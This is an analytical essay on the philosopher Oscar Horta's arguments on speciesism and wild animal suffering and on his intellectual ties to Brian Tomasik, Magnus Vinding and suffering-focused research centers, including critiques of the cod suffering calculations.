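# Oscar Horta's influence on suffering-focused ethics and research on risks of future suffering

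## Horta, Tomasik, Vinding and the two research centers

Oscar Horta is a moral philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain who works on the ethics of how humans treat other animals. Horta has mainly argued that nobody is justified in giving a being less consideration because of its species, and that suffering outweighs happiness among animals living in the wild. Over roughly the same years, a small group of writers has argued that preventing suffering, including suffering in the far future, should come before nearly every other moral aim. Most of them are close to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. Two of these writers, Brian Tomasik and Magnus Vinding, each helped to start a research organization. Their ideas overlap heavily with Horta's, and Horta has cited them both. Influence ran in both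 directions, so working out who took which ideas from whom needs some care.

### Horta and Animal Ethics

Horta was born in Vigo in 1974. He was already campaigning for veganism in the mid-1990s, took a philosophy degree in 1999 and finished a doctoral thesis on speciesism in 2007. In *What Is Speciesism?* (2010), he defines speciesism as the "unjustified disadvantageous consideration or treatment" of those who do not count as members of a certain species. For example, someone might be horrified to see a dog spend its life in a narrow crate but not be bothered by a pig living in one. If the pig suffers as much as the dog would, and nothing else justifies the difference, that person is discriminating against the pig.

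Because this definition includes the word "unjustified", anthropocentrism, the view that human interests count for more than those of other animals, is a form of speciesism only if it lacks a justification. Horta therefore still has to argue that it does. The definition is also broad. In the Sentience Institute's *Oscar Horta of the University of Santiago de Compostela* (2020), a podcast interview, Horta explains that someone who disregards animals because they are less intelligent is also a speciesist, just as a man who keeps women out of a job because he thinks them less able is a sexist. Horta thinks this work on speciesism is probably a more significant contribution than the work on wild animals.

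Wild animal suffering is the suffering of animals outside human control, from causes such as hunger, disease, weather and predators. In his best-known paper on it, Horta argues against what he calls the idyllic view of nature, the belief that happiness prevails in the wild. He bases his argument on how many offspring most animals have and how few survive.

Horta founded the nonprofit Animal Ethics with Daniel Dorado and Leah McKelvie. He dates its founding to 2013 in an interview (Horta, Morgado and Ludolf 2026, *Oscar Horta*), but other accounts say 2012. The founders wanted to work on subjects that other animal advocates were not addressing: speciesism itself, wild animals, invertebrates, and animals who will live in the future. Horta told the Sentience Institute that wild animal suffering was the main motive. The group mostly tries to change attitudes because it believes this will help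 animals more in the long run than slightly reducing the number killed next year.

### Tomasik, Vinding and their organizations

Tomasik is an American researcher, born in 1987, who studied computer science, mathematics and statistics and worked as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013. He first posted a collection of essays on utilitarianism in June 2006 and renamed it *Essays on Reducing Suffering* in 2008, according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The collection now has more than 130 articles. According to the entry on Tomasik at the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, he is perhaps more responsible than any other individual for establishing the field of wild animal welfare. Even if this overstates his role, it suggests that others did not get their concern for wild animals solely from Horta.

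In July 2013 Tomasik co-founded the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) to study future suffering. It took its present name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), in March 2020. It chose not to put the word "suffering" in the name because academics tended to hear it as a reference to direct charity or to activism on near-term causes. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) gave a change of strategy as one reason for the new name, since it had moved to London and now wanted to build a research community working on s-risks. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. For example, people could carry Earth's ecosystems to many other planets, where animals would starve and fall ill as they do here. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, take the spread of wild animals beyond Earth seriously as a danger. CLR's own research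 is mostly about how to avoid conflict between advanced AI systems.

Vinding has a mathematics degree from the University of Copenhagen and has written books on speciesism, suffering-focused ethics and politics. In 2020 Vinding and Tobias Baumann, a former quantitative trader who writes about s-risks, founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) says it studies suffering-focused ethics and how to avoid worst-case outcomes such as s-risks, and that it aims to cover all sentient beings, now and in the long-term future. On the *About* page of a personal website, Vinding reports leaving CRS in 2026 to do independent research.

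### What suffering-focused ethics covers

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering over creating happiness. In a general introduction to these views, Knutsson and Vinding find it urgent to relieve people who are starving, but not to give more intense pleasure to someone whose life has no problems. (Simon Knutsson works part-time on texts for CRS.) Anyone who agrees has the basic intuition behind these views, though it leaves open how much priority to give suffering.

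Strict negative utilitarians hold that only the reduction of suffering counts and that happiness adds nothing to the value of an outcome. Knutsson and Vinding discuss an objection from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who imagines a choice between a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache, and no world at all. The strict negative utilitarian has to choose no world, which Hurka calls absurd. People with weaker versions of the view can avoid this conclusion because they give happiness some weight of its own and hold that reducing suffering is generally more important. They can therefore say that the happiness of billions outweighs one brief toothache.

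Other suffering-focused views are not utilitarian. The philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson proposed a binding rule against benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when this means death, degradation or unbearable suffering for someone else. Some authors combine a central duty to minimize suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. Knutsson and Vinding say that no sharp line separates suffering-focused views from the rest, and that the difference is one of degree. The question of whether Horta is suffering-focused may therefore have no yes-or-no answer, and it is more useful to look at what Horta has said.

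### Horta's own view

In *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, Horta (2010) considers the worry that trying to help wild animals might reduce total happiness in nature. He replies that this worry should not deter egalitarians, prioritarians, sufficientarians and negative utilitarians, since all of them would help those who suffer a great harm even at the risk of making better-off individuals less happy. He adds in parentheses, "I am myself sympathetic to this view."

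It helps to have a case with numbers in it (made-up numbers; nobody can measure wellbeing like this). A frog's life stands at −10, meaning that it holds more suffering than happiness, and a deer's life stands at +20. We can raise the frog to −5, but the deer will lose some happiness and drop to +14. The total falls from 10 to 9, so a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, leaves things alone. The people on Horta's list have reasons to go ahead:

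- Egalitarians care about reducing inequality, among other things (as Animal Ethics stresses in its explanation of the term, no egalitarian cares *only* about inequality). The gap between the two animals shrinks from 30 to 19.
- Prioritarians count a benefit for more the worse off its recipient is. If they give the frog enough extra weight, its gain of 5 beats the deer's loss of 6.
- Sufficientarians want everyone to reach an acceptable level. If that level is zero, the frog is below it and the deer stays comfortably above.
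- Negative utilitarians look only at the suffering, which falls from 10 to 5.

These people disagree about other cases. Suppose one frog's welfare is −40 and another's is −10, and we can raise either the first by 5 or the second by 6. A negative utilitarian who adds up suffering helps the second frog, because that removes more of it. Someone who gives heavy extra weight to the worst off helps the first. Horta's "I am sympathetic" in the 2010 parenthesis is a mild endorsement of what the four positions have in common, and it doesn't indicate which frog he would help.

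Two later publications help narrow down Horta's own position. In *Egalitarianism and Animals*, Horta (2016) argues that egalitarians must reject speciesism and should give priority to nonhuman animals, who are worse off than humans, but a philosopher can argue this without being an egalitarian. A footnote in *Las éticas centradas en el sufrimiento y sus implicaciones*, a Spanish-language paper on suffering-focused ethics by Rozas, Cancino Rodezno and Horta (2021), is better evidence. They observe that one can defend such an ethics from positions that pay special attention to whoever is worst off, and add in the note that they would hold these positions themselves, although they do not defend them there against the alternatives. They go on to mention egalitarian, prioritarian and sufficientarian versions, and separately a utilitarian one.

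The most natural reading is that Horta accepts a priority for suffering and combines it with special concern for the worst off. The note is short, has three signatories, and does not show which of the three versions Horta prefers. But it is evidence against calling Horta a strict negative utilitarian, which the 2010 parenthesis alone does not rule out.

In *Morals is about the ultimate reasons why you do things*, Koeder (2018) asked Horta whether helping others is a duty. Horta declined to talk in terms of duties but said that our reasons to save others from a harm are just as strong as our reasons not to inflict a similar harm ourselves. This remark compares causing a harm with failing to prevent one, so it has no bearing on how suffering compares with happiness. It does explain why Horta thinks we have reason to help a fawn dying of disease, even though no human is to blame.

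In 2010, Horta was also careful not to rest the case for wild animals on the priority of suffering. He says that if suffering outweighs happiness in nature, even a classical utilitarian has no reason to protect nature for the sake of the wellbeing in it. A reader could therefore accept the whole argument without holding a suffering-focused view. For this reason, Tomasik and Vinding probably did not get the priority of suffering from Horta. His arguments about nature and about species are more likely to have influenced them.

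### Institutional ties and evidence of influence

Tomasik is the link between the two research centers, since he co-founded one and advises both. The *Team* page of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) lists Tomasik as an adviser and Knutsson as a part-time contributor, but does not list Horta. Horta has advised other groups, including the Sentience Institute, which studies how to widen humanity's moral concern, and the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, whose purpose is at least close to that of CRS. CRS said in its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that all its funding came from individual donors, which rules out grants from Animal Ethics or the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) at that time. CLR had received more than $1.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry.

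Ties of this sort show that people had the opportunity to influence one another, but showing that they did requires more specific evidence, and the kinds found in the written record vary in strength. A citation shows that an author knew of a work, but may show little else if the work is one of many cited together. Rozas and colleagues, for example, cite Vinding's 2020 book as one of several uses of the term "suffering-focused ethics". Thanks in an acknowledgment show personal contact, usually without saying what came of it. Joint work shows more extensive contact, but it is usually hard to tell from it who contributed which idea. The best evidence is explicit credit, where an author names the person who supplied a particular step in the work or first drew attention to a problem. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, for instance, has credited Horta with prompting his interest in wild animal suffering.

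Horta's 2010 paper credits Yew-Kwang Ng and "Alan Dawrst" with having shown that reproductive strategies are crucial to the balance of suffering and happiness in nature. Dawrst was Tomasik's pen name, and the cited essay, dated 2009, was on Tomasik's website. In this earliest clear credit between Horta and the founders of the two centers, Horta is crediting Tomasik, three years before the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) existed.

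Similar conclusions are much weaker evidence of Horta's influence than one might expect, because the people involved had common sources. Ng, an economist, proposed a science of animal wellbeing, "welfare biology", in 1995, before Horta's 2010 paper. David Pearce, the philosopher who wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* and wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, has links to Horta, Tomasik and Baumann. Horta cites Pearce on predators and thanks him for comments on the 2010 paper. Tomasik and Pearce appeared together on a podcast in 2018, and Pearce wrote an endorsement for Baumann's book on s-risks, which CRS prints in *How Can We Best Reduce Suffering?* Someone who had read Ng and Pearce could have come to believe that nature contains more suffering than happiness, and that humans should eventually do something about it, without reading Horta. It is stronger evidence of his influence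 if the same person writes about "the idyllic view of nature" and cites Horta for it.

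## The argument that suffering prevails in nature

Some people value nature for its species and ecosystems, or for its usefulness to humans. They don't rely on the idyllic view of nature and may not care whether the animals are happy. Horta wrote the 2010 paper for people who do care about the animals' happiness.

Someone might object that we cannot know what an animal feels. Horta grants that we can't be certain, but thinks we can make informed guesses from what happens to animals during their lives. He adds that if the objection were sound, it would also leave the idyllic view of nature without support.

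### From reproduction to suffering

Horta begins by observing that when people think of wild animals, they tend to picture tigers, elephants and whales, or perhaps gazelles, and nearly always adults. An adult gazelle that dies horribly may still have had a decent life until then. But most animals are small and never reach adulthood, so the gazelle is a poor guide to their lives. This gives us a reason to distrust the impression that wild lives are good, though it doesn't yet show that they are bad.

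Horta then introduces an equation for population growth that Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, t is time, r is the rate at which the population would grow if nothing held it back, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support. Suppose r is 0.5 a year and a lake can support 1,000 frogs. With 100 frogs in the lake, the population grows at 0.5 × 100 × 0.9 = 45 frogs a year. With 1,000 frogs, the part in brackets is zero and growth stops.

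Biologists borrowed the letters r and K to name two reproductive strategies. K-selected animals, such as elephants, have few offspring and invest heavily in each. r-selected animals, such as cod, have very many offspring, most of which die young. Horta says this is a simplification and that many species mix the two strategies.

He also reads the equation loosely, defining K correctly but then treating it as a measure of how well offspring survive, so that r-selected animals have a low K. If a bay can support a million cod and a reserve can support 300 elephants, the cod have a much higher K, even though a newborn elephant is far more likely to reach adulthood than a newly hatched cod.

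The argument depends only on the fact that populations don't grow forever, so it doesn't need the equation. In a stable population, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to replace it, however many it had. Tomasik (2015), in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, quotes lifetime offspring totals from a book by Fred Hapgood: 20 cubs for a lioness, 1,000 young for a mouse, 20,000 for a trout, and a million or more for a cod. Two of the 20 cubs replace the lioness and her mate, so even among lions about 18 in 20 die too early to replace anyone. Among cod, all but two in a million do. This part of the argument is very hard to dispute.

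Horta accepts that many animals die before they can feel anything. Most of those that do become sentient starve or are killed by predators soon afterwards. These animals have almost no time to enjoy anything and their deaths are probably painful, so he concludes that their lives contain more suffering than happiness. Since r-selection is widespread among invertebrates, fish, amphibians and reptiles, he infers that most sentient animals have such lives, and that there is far more suffering than happiness in nature.

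That last inference needs more support. Suppose 100 animals have lives worth −1 each and a single survivor has a life worth +200. Nearly all the lives are bad, but the total is +100. Horta needs to show that the many short lives outweigh the few long ones. He recognizes part of this difficulty, conceding that a very short life can't contain much suffering and that some of these animals may have nervous systems too simple for sentience. He answers that so many animals die for each one that survives that these points don't change the result, and he uses cod as an example.

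### The cod calculation

Horta takes an estimate of 33,700 tons of Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine in 2007 and assumes an average weight of 33.7 kg (too high, as he says), which gives about a million fish. He assumes that each lays 2 million eggs at a time, that an egg has a 0.1 chance of becoming a young fish, that young fish have a 0.1 chance of being sentient, and that each suffers for ten seconds before it dies:

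1,000,000 × 2,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 seconds = 200 billion seconds

This comes to about 6,338 years of suffering every time the cod spawn. Horta calls his assumptions extremely conservative, but he assumes that all one million cod lay eggs, when only the females do. Correcting this halves the total.

Even so, the figure covers only suffering, so we can't use it to judge whether suffering outweighs happiness. The following rough calculation is not Horta's. Suppose that a million adults spawn once a year, are certainly sentient and have good lives. Each year then contains a million fish-years of happiness and 6,338 years of suffering, so suffering prevails only if dying is more than about 158 times as intense as the adults' average happiness. It seems unfair to treat the adults as certainly sentient when the young are given only a 0.1 chance of sentience. If the adults are given the same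 chance, the threshold falls to about 16.

Starving to death could be 16 times as bad for a cod as ordinary life is good for a contented one, and 158 times isn't absurd either. But the conclusion then depends on a guess about intensity, and the 6,338-year figure is not evidence for that guess.

Horta (2020), in *Confutando la Visione Idilliaca della Natura*, an updated Italian version of the paper, says that the old estimates looked too moderate. He now counts only the mothers, gives each egg a 0.5 chance of hatching and each young fish a 0.9 chance of being sentient, and assumes ten minutes of suffering:

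500,000 × 2,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 600 seconds = 270 trillion seconds

That is about 8.5 million years per spawning, or 1,350 times the earlier total. He gives no source for the largest change, from ten seconds to ten minutes. As evidence that the larvae are sentient, he points out that they already have centralized nervous systems.

This time Horta compares the suffering with adult life. He accepts that adults may well enjoy more than they suffer, but he divides the total by the number of mothers and gets 17.1 years of suffering among the young for each year of an adult's life. Including the fathers, whom he leaves out, lowers the ratio to about 8.5, so suffering still clearly outweighs enjoyment if the two are equally intense. The revised version therefore supports a claim about the balance of suffering and enjoyment, but only because of the new inputs.

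### Who credited whom

Horta credits Ng and "Dawrst", Tomasik's pseudonym, where the argument turns to reproductive strategies, so he was drawing on Tomasik for its most important step. The later Italian version cites *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* at the same point, under Tomasik's real name.

Tomasik did not cite Horta in turn in the 2015 journal version of that essay. He opens by saying that academics have seldom discussed suffering in the wild and lists ten publications as notable exceptions, from Steve Sapontzis in 1984 to Beril Sözmen in 2013, none of them by Horta. The essay dates from 2009, before Horta's paper came out, but Tomasik had clearly updated the list since then. Although he may well have read Horta by 2015, nothing in the essay indicates that he drew on Horta's work.

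*Research Plans 2016* (2016), by the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), provides better evidence of Horta's influence. FRI calls Tomasik's essay "seminal" and says that, together with writings by others such as Ng, Pearce and Horta, it led to a growing new movement. FRI was asking for $180,000 at the time, and Tomasik was going to lead the research, so FRI had an obvious interest in praising his essay but less to gain from naming Horta.

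FRI also cites Horta in planning a survey on attitudes to spreading life to other planets. It thought spreading life would be very bad because the typical life in nature likely contains more suffering than happiness. Its only reference for this claim is Horta's 2010 paper (attributed to the wrong journal, one with nearly the same title). Horta had built his argument partly on the work of Tomasik, whose own organization was now citing it. FRI could have cited Tomasik instead, so the citation shows that it treated Horta's paper as an authority, but not that it first learned the argument from him.

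The rest of the plan goes further into measurement than Horta did. FRI wanted to ask entomologists how insects typically die, and to find out whether levels of the stress hormone cortisol reveal anything about how wild animals fare. Horta's argument depends on how animals die and how bad this is for them, which he had to guess in 2010. FRI also planned to study gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population by biased inheritance.

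### Insects and the prevention of wild lives

Tomasik gives much more weight to tiny animals. He cites an estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> insects and a similar number of copepods, which are very small crustaceans. He multiplies the amount of possible suffering by the probability that it exists. If insects had only a one in a thousand chance of being sentient (a made-up figure), the expected number of sentient insects would still be 10<sup>15</sup>. Tomasik accepts that smaller brains may mean less intense feelings, which would reduce the total suffering. Horta uses the same method when he gives young cod a 0.1 chance of sentience, so they differ mainly in emphasis. This difference matters in practice because, if insects make up most of the total, a program to help deer will hardly affect it.

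Tomasik also considers an objection that Horta leaves out, that animals would kill themselves if life in the wild were so bad. He replies that most animals probably don't understand death, and that an animal's will to live can be partly separate from how good it feels. Hens in battery cages don't often kill themselves either. Many animals would also gain little by killing themselves. A beetle's thousand offspring, for example, might feel roughly neutral until they begin to die, when most of their suffering would occur.

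The two differ most over whether to prevent wild animals from existing. Tomasik says this may be the most humane option in some or even many cases. He compares it with a familiar argument against factory farming, that a broiler hen would be better off never existing than spending 45 days in cramped conditions. By the same reasoning, paving over a meadow might spare many insects a bad life. But he cautions that many people value wilderness, and that attacking it would make enemies for the cause. He also thinks environmental protection, especially against climate change, may make it easier for the powers that develop advanced AI to compromise.

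Horta emphasizes aid, research and opposition to speciesism. A 2017 chapter of his is subtitled *The Case for Aiding Animals in Nature*. In the 2010 paper he answers people who say that intervening is too dangerous, or that we have no right to do it. He says that humans alter ecosystems all the time for farming and mining, and that nobody would raise these objections if humans were starving. He concludes that the objections are speciesist. I think that's partly right, but a person can worry about side effects without prejudice. For example, feeding deer through a hard winter may leave more deer to starve in the next one.

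Horta concedes that we would have reason to reduce suffering in nature even if happiness prevailed there, especially in ways that don't prevent animals from existing. A vaccine that spares a fox a painful disease is good for the fox whether or not suffering prevails in nature. But before preventing the fox from existing, a classical utilitarian would need to know whether its life would have been good. Objections to the claim that suffering prevails therefore matter more for Tomasik's proposal than for Horta's.

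### The error in Ng's proof

In 1995, Ng gave two arguments that suffering prevails in nature. The first, which resembles Horta's, was that most species have large broods and animals that die before mating probably have bad lives. The second was a mathematical proof of what Ng called the Buddhist Premise, that evolution produces more suffering than enjoyment. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng (2019) found a mistake in the proof.

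In the model, an animal that reproduces experiences enjoyment E, an animal that fails experiences suffering S, and n animals fail for each one that succeeds. Feelings motivate animals but use up resources, so natural selection favors a large difference between how success and failure feel, with low average resource use. When failure is common, intense suffering uses a lot of resources because so many animals experience it. The model therefore predicts that S is smaller than E. Suffering prevails only if the animals that fail suffer more in total than the one that succeeds enjoys, that is, if nS > E.

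Ng thought this followed from two assumptions: that suffering and enjoyment are equally cheap to produce, and that each extra unit of cost buys less feeling than the one before. It doesn't. Suppose ten animals fail for each success, and the amount of feeling equals the cost raised to some power:

- With a power of 1/4, E is about 2.15 times S. The ten failures suffer 10S between them, so suffering prevails by more than four to one.
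- With a power of 1/2, E is exactly 10S and the two sides tie.
- With a power of 3/4, which is Groff and Ng's own example, E is 1,000S and enjoyment prevails by a hundred to one.

All three satisfy Ng's assumptions. Groff and Ng replace the faulty condition with a stricter one, which requires the *square* of the function to show diminishing returns too. They know of no clear evidence on whether it does. They also try a logarithmic function, which fits findings about how people perceive differences in length. Whether suffering prevails then depends on how intense an animal's feelings are, and more intense feelings shift the balance towards suffering.

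Groff and Ng name Horta among those who cited the 1995 paper, and call for more agnosticism across the literature. But Horta's 2010 argument doesn't use the faulty proof. The error weakens Tomasik's case more, because he quotes the Buddhist Premise word for word in support of his conclusion. The model still poses a difficulty for Horta, because it suggests that where a great many animals die young, each may suffer less. In a blog post, *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, Groff (there named Freitas-Groff) cautions that both the old and the corrected models are likely to be deeply flawed, and that suffering may very well dominate.

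### The case for happier wild lives

The philosophers Browning and Veit (2023) reply more directly to Horta, Ng and Tomasik in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, arguing that deaths in the wild may hurt less than we imagine. The explorer David Livingstone described feeling "dreamy" in a lion's grip, and rats exposed to cats became less sensitive to pain, an effect that an opioid-blocking drug reversed. These examples are some evidence about mammals that encounter predators, but little evidence about fish larvae that starve.

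Browning and Veit also think that earlier authors listed many bad things in wild animals' lives but hardly looked for the good ones. Animals suffer from hunger but also enjoy eating. Young animals play, birds may enjoy singing, and simply being alive could be mildly pleasant, since an animal that enjoys existing has more reason to keep itself alive. Even an animal that dies in its first week might have had some of these pleasures. They don't claim to know whether the good outweighs the bad, and in an article for The Conversation they grant that it may not for some short-lived animals.

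Browning and Veit's strongest point is that total suffering may not exceed total happiness even if most lives are bad. They illustrate this by reworking Horta's cod example. One spawning produces 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days, while the two fish that survive live 16 years each. Browning and Veit rate the suffering at 100 out of 100 and the adults' happiness at only 0.1, and say that happiness still outweighs suffering by more than eight to one.

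Their own inputs give about five to one. More seriously, they compare a single spawning with two whole lifetimes. Cod can spawn year after year, and after more than five spawnings, suffering prevails on the same inputs. The last column of the table applies the earlier check to each version, assuming that adults are certainly sentient.

| Version | Chance that an egg becomes a sentient fish | Suffering per fish | Spawnings | Suffering prevails if dying is more intense than adult happiness by a factor of |
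|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horta, 2010 | 0.01 | 10 seconds | Every adult, once a year | 158 |
| Horta, 2020 | 0.45 | 10 minutes | Half the adults, once a year | 0.12 |
| Browning and Veit | 0.01 | 10 seconds | Once per pair, in a lifetime | about 5,000 |

These thresholds are so far apart that the cod example doesn't show which side is right. We would need to know when young fish become sentient, how long they take to die and how bad dying is for them, and nobody has measured these things well enough. I find it plausible that suffering prevails among animals like cod, but the evidence is too weak to justify Horta's phrase "very strong reasons".

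### Replies

Horta doesn't appear to have answered either paper. The Italian version came out a year after Groff and Ng's correction and doesn't mention it, but this means little because the version translates a text from 2017. Horta's nonprofit, Animal Ethics, still makes the argument from reproductive strategies in *Why wild animal suffering matters* (2023). The wider dispute has continued on the EA Forum, where *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, a post that links to *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, appeared in February 2026.

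Vinding replied in the comments under Freitas-Groff's post. He pointed out that "suffering predominates" can mean that there is more suffering than happiness, that the suffering is bad to a greater degree than the happiness is good, or that we have stronger moral reasons to attend to the suffering. Someone could deny the first and still accept either of the others. To support an asymmetry between suffering and happiness, Vinding compared relieving a person under torture with raising a sleeping person to a corresponding level of happiness. He expects most people to reject the view that these are equally valuable, which symmetry would imply.

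This reply departs from Horta's 2010 strategy, which was meant to persuade classical utilitarians too and so requires that there be more suffering than happiness. Vinding doubts that any amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering, so he thinks the case for concern about wild animals holds even if most of them have good lives. Freitas-Groff answered that his paper was only about the quantities of suffering and happiness, and that he found a moral asymmetry between the two untenable.

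## Rejecting speciesism and widening moral concern

A young cod's suffering gives us a reason to act only if the cod's interests matter. In his work on speciesism, Horta argues that they matter as much as similar human interests.

### What counts as speciesism

The psychologist Richard Ryder, who coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, preferred to use it only when people defend discrimination by appealing to species. Horta admits that there is a sound argument for this narrow definition, but he keeps his broader one because people also use "racism" and "sexism" broadly, and he thinks a different standard for speciesism would cause confusion.

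The philosopher Mary Midgley thought the comparison between speciesism and racism failed. She said we must know an animal's species to know how to treat it, because species differ in the water, bedding and company they need. Horta replies with the example of two equally ill patients, one with liver disease and one with heart disease. They need different treatments, but neither matters less than the other. Likewise, a hen and a human can have different needs that deserve equal weight.

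People can also discriminate without harming anyone. In *Speciesism*, Horta describes a vegan who avoids harming animals but gives money only to humans, because she thinks our species should always come first. Horta counts her as a speciesist. This matters for wild animals because a rule against harming them would do nothing about hunger or disease.

Horta's definition of speciesism includes the word "unjustified", which makes speciesism wrong by definition. Jaquet argues against defining it this way in *Is Speciesism Wrong by Definition?*. A drawback of Horta's definition is that we can't say how common speciesism is until we have settled whether favoring humans is justified. Some philosophers have begun to question the usual assumption that speciesism is very common, but Jaquet (2025) defends it in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*.

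### The argument from species overlap

Babies and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities reason less well than some animals do, but we don't think their pain matters less. An inability to reason therefore can't make a pig's pain matter less, so human interests don't count for more just because humans can reason.

The argument also works against people who appeal to relationships, for example by saying that we owe more to those we sympathize with or to those with some power in society. Horta's counterexample is an orphaned baby with nobody to take care of it. He avoids the argument's older name, "argument from marginal cases", because lacking a capacity doesn't make anyone a marginal member of their species.

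The argument from species overlap does not work against criteria that nobody can check. Some people say that humans have a higher status or a special link to God, or that they matter more by definition. Horta answers that these people are assuming what they need to prove.

It is harder to answer the view that moral consideration depends on belonging to a species whose members *typically* reason. This view includes babies and leaves out pigs. Horta says that it still relies on species membership, so it also assumes its conclusion. This objection is rather quick, since a defender could say that the species' typical capacities explain why membership matters. A better reply might be to imagine a pig that learned to reason and talk. The view implies that this pig would still count for less than a human who could do neither, which is hard to believe.

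Someone could also accept the uncomfortable conclusion and say that humans who can't reason do matter less. Horta has two other arguments that don't depend on rejecting this:

- The argument from relevance starts from the purpose of moral consideration. We are deciding whose interests to take into account when our choices could harm or benefit them. Any sentient being can be better or worse off, so sentience is what should matter.
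- The argument from impartiality asks us to imagine that we don't yet know whether we will be born human. Horta thinks that nobody who considered this honestly would choose a world where humans favor humans.

Horta believes that either of these arguments would be enough if it were sound. But the argument from relevance shows more clearly that animals count than that they count equally. Someone could agree that a pig's pain matters and still give it half the weight of a human's. The argument from species overlap challenges that position, because this person would need to explain why a baby's pain doesn't get half weight too. A critic could say the argument from impartiality assumes too much, since we imagine being born as a pig only if we already think pigs belong in the comparison.

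### Opposing speciesism without defending nature

Horta ends his 2010 paper on the idyllic view of nature by advising people to open a debate about intervening in nature, to oppose speciesism in a way that is clearly separate from environmentalism, and to research ways of helping.

Animal protection and environmentalism can conflict, though many people think of them as a single cause. If hedgehogs on an island are eating the eggs of a rare bird, for example, an environmentalist may want to kill the hedgehogs to save the bird species. Someone who rejects speciesism would consider how each hedgehog and each bird is affected, and wouldn't give the birds extra weight for being rare. Horta says in the abstract of a 2017 chapter that we have strong reasons to help wild animals even when this conflicts with environmentalist aims.

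Some of this help already exists. In *Speciesism*, Horta mentions people who rescue trapped animals, build shelters for vulnerable ones and run hospitals for orphaned and injured ones.

### What Vinding took from Horta

In chapter 11 of *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) makes much the same case. He argues that species membership has no bearing on how much a being matters, uses species overlap to answer people who disagree, and concludes that we should help wild animals even when humans didn't cause their suffering.

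Vinding cites Horta throughout his footnotes. On speciesism in general, he lists Horta with Ryder, Animal Ethics and an earlier work of his own. He also cites Horta on wild animals, on interventions already carried out, and on bias against vegans. The best evidence of influence is the footnote on species overlap, where he refers readers to Horta alone for a deeper treatment. But Vinding had been publishing on these subjects since 2014, so this 2020 footnote doesn't show where he first came across the species overlap argument.

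Part I of the book, which argues for prioritizing suffering, also cites Horta. In chapter 1, Vinding lists five of Horta's works in support of the claim that suffering prevails in most animals' lives, though the abstract of one of them, *What Is Speciesism?*, is about something else. In chapter 6, he takes his description of egalitarianism from Horta and reasons that those who suffer most are among the worst off, so egalitarians should give priority to relieving their suffering. This is one of many arguments for the priority of suffering in the book, and most of the arguments about happiness and suffering in chapter 1 come from other philosophers, such as Jamie Mayerfeld, David Benatar and Karl Popper.

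In the acknowledgments, Vinding writes that Pearce has "probably influenced my views on ethics more than anyone else", and that the book would not exist without Pearce's work. He thanks Tomasik for inspiration and points to how often the book cites him. He also thanks Mayerfeld, Ryder and two other philosophers for work that greatly influenced the book. He thanks Horta and 18 other people for commenting on an early draft. Horta could therefore have influenced the text directly, but Vinding doesn't name him among its main influences. Vinding does recommend donating to three organizations, including Animal Ethics, the nonprofit that Horta co-founded.

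Vinding cites a 1996 American poll in which 67 percent of people agreed that an animal's right to live free of suffering is just as important as a person's. He infers that the main difficulty may be getting people to act on what they already say they believe. He thinks most vegans neglect wild animals because of what he calls perpetrator bias, the tendency to react more strongly to suffering when someone is to blame for it, which is not the case when animals suffer in a drought.

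### Minds without bodies

In 2019, scientists partly revived the brains of dead pigs in an isolated chamber. The brains reportedly did not regain consciousness, but Vinding thinks it is hard to rule out that they had some brief experiences. A brain in a chamber can't scream or pull away, so we might not notice if it were in agony. The same would be true of a mind running on computer hardware, if such a mind could feel anything.

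Vinding thinks that artificial minds could one day far outnumber animals. Even a modest probability of this could make them a more important concern than beings alive today. People created factory farming for economic gain, and it now harms billions of animals a year. He sees this as a warning that our descendants might treat artificial minds in a similar way for similar reasons.

It isn't obvious what to campaign for now. People find it easier to relate to a pig than to a future computer program. But they also eat pigs, which gives them a motive to resist the argument, while few people have habits that depend on harming future minds. Vinding's compromise is to talk about today's animals using arguments that apply to any being that can suffer.

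He doesn't cite Horta for this extension. In *Speciesism*, Horta says that if sentience is what matters, we would also have to consider artificial conscious beings and prevent futures in which they suffer. On preventing such futures, Horta draws on the founders of the Center for Reducing Suffering, citing Vinding's 2020 book and Baumann's 2022 book on s-risks.

Effective altruists often call this sort of work "moral circle expansion", meaning that it widens the set of beings whose interests people and institutions take into account. Vinding uses a version of the phrase in the title of chapter 11. In Horta's *Speciesism*, the phrase appears only in the reference list, in the title of a 2021 paper by Jacy Reese Anthis and Eze Paez. They describe moral circle expansion as a promising strategy to influence the far future, but Horta cites them for the simpler point that any new sentient beings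 would deserve equal consideration.

### Could wider concern increase suffering?

Vinding ends chapter 11 by warning that reducing suffering and widening the moral circle are different goals, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the same actions were best for both. Widening the circle could even make things worse. Many people believe happiness for some can outweigh extreme suffering for others. Some think factory farms are good for the animals in them, since those animals would otherwise never have lived, and many more think life in the wild is good on balance. If these people cared more about animals, they might want more animals to exist.

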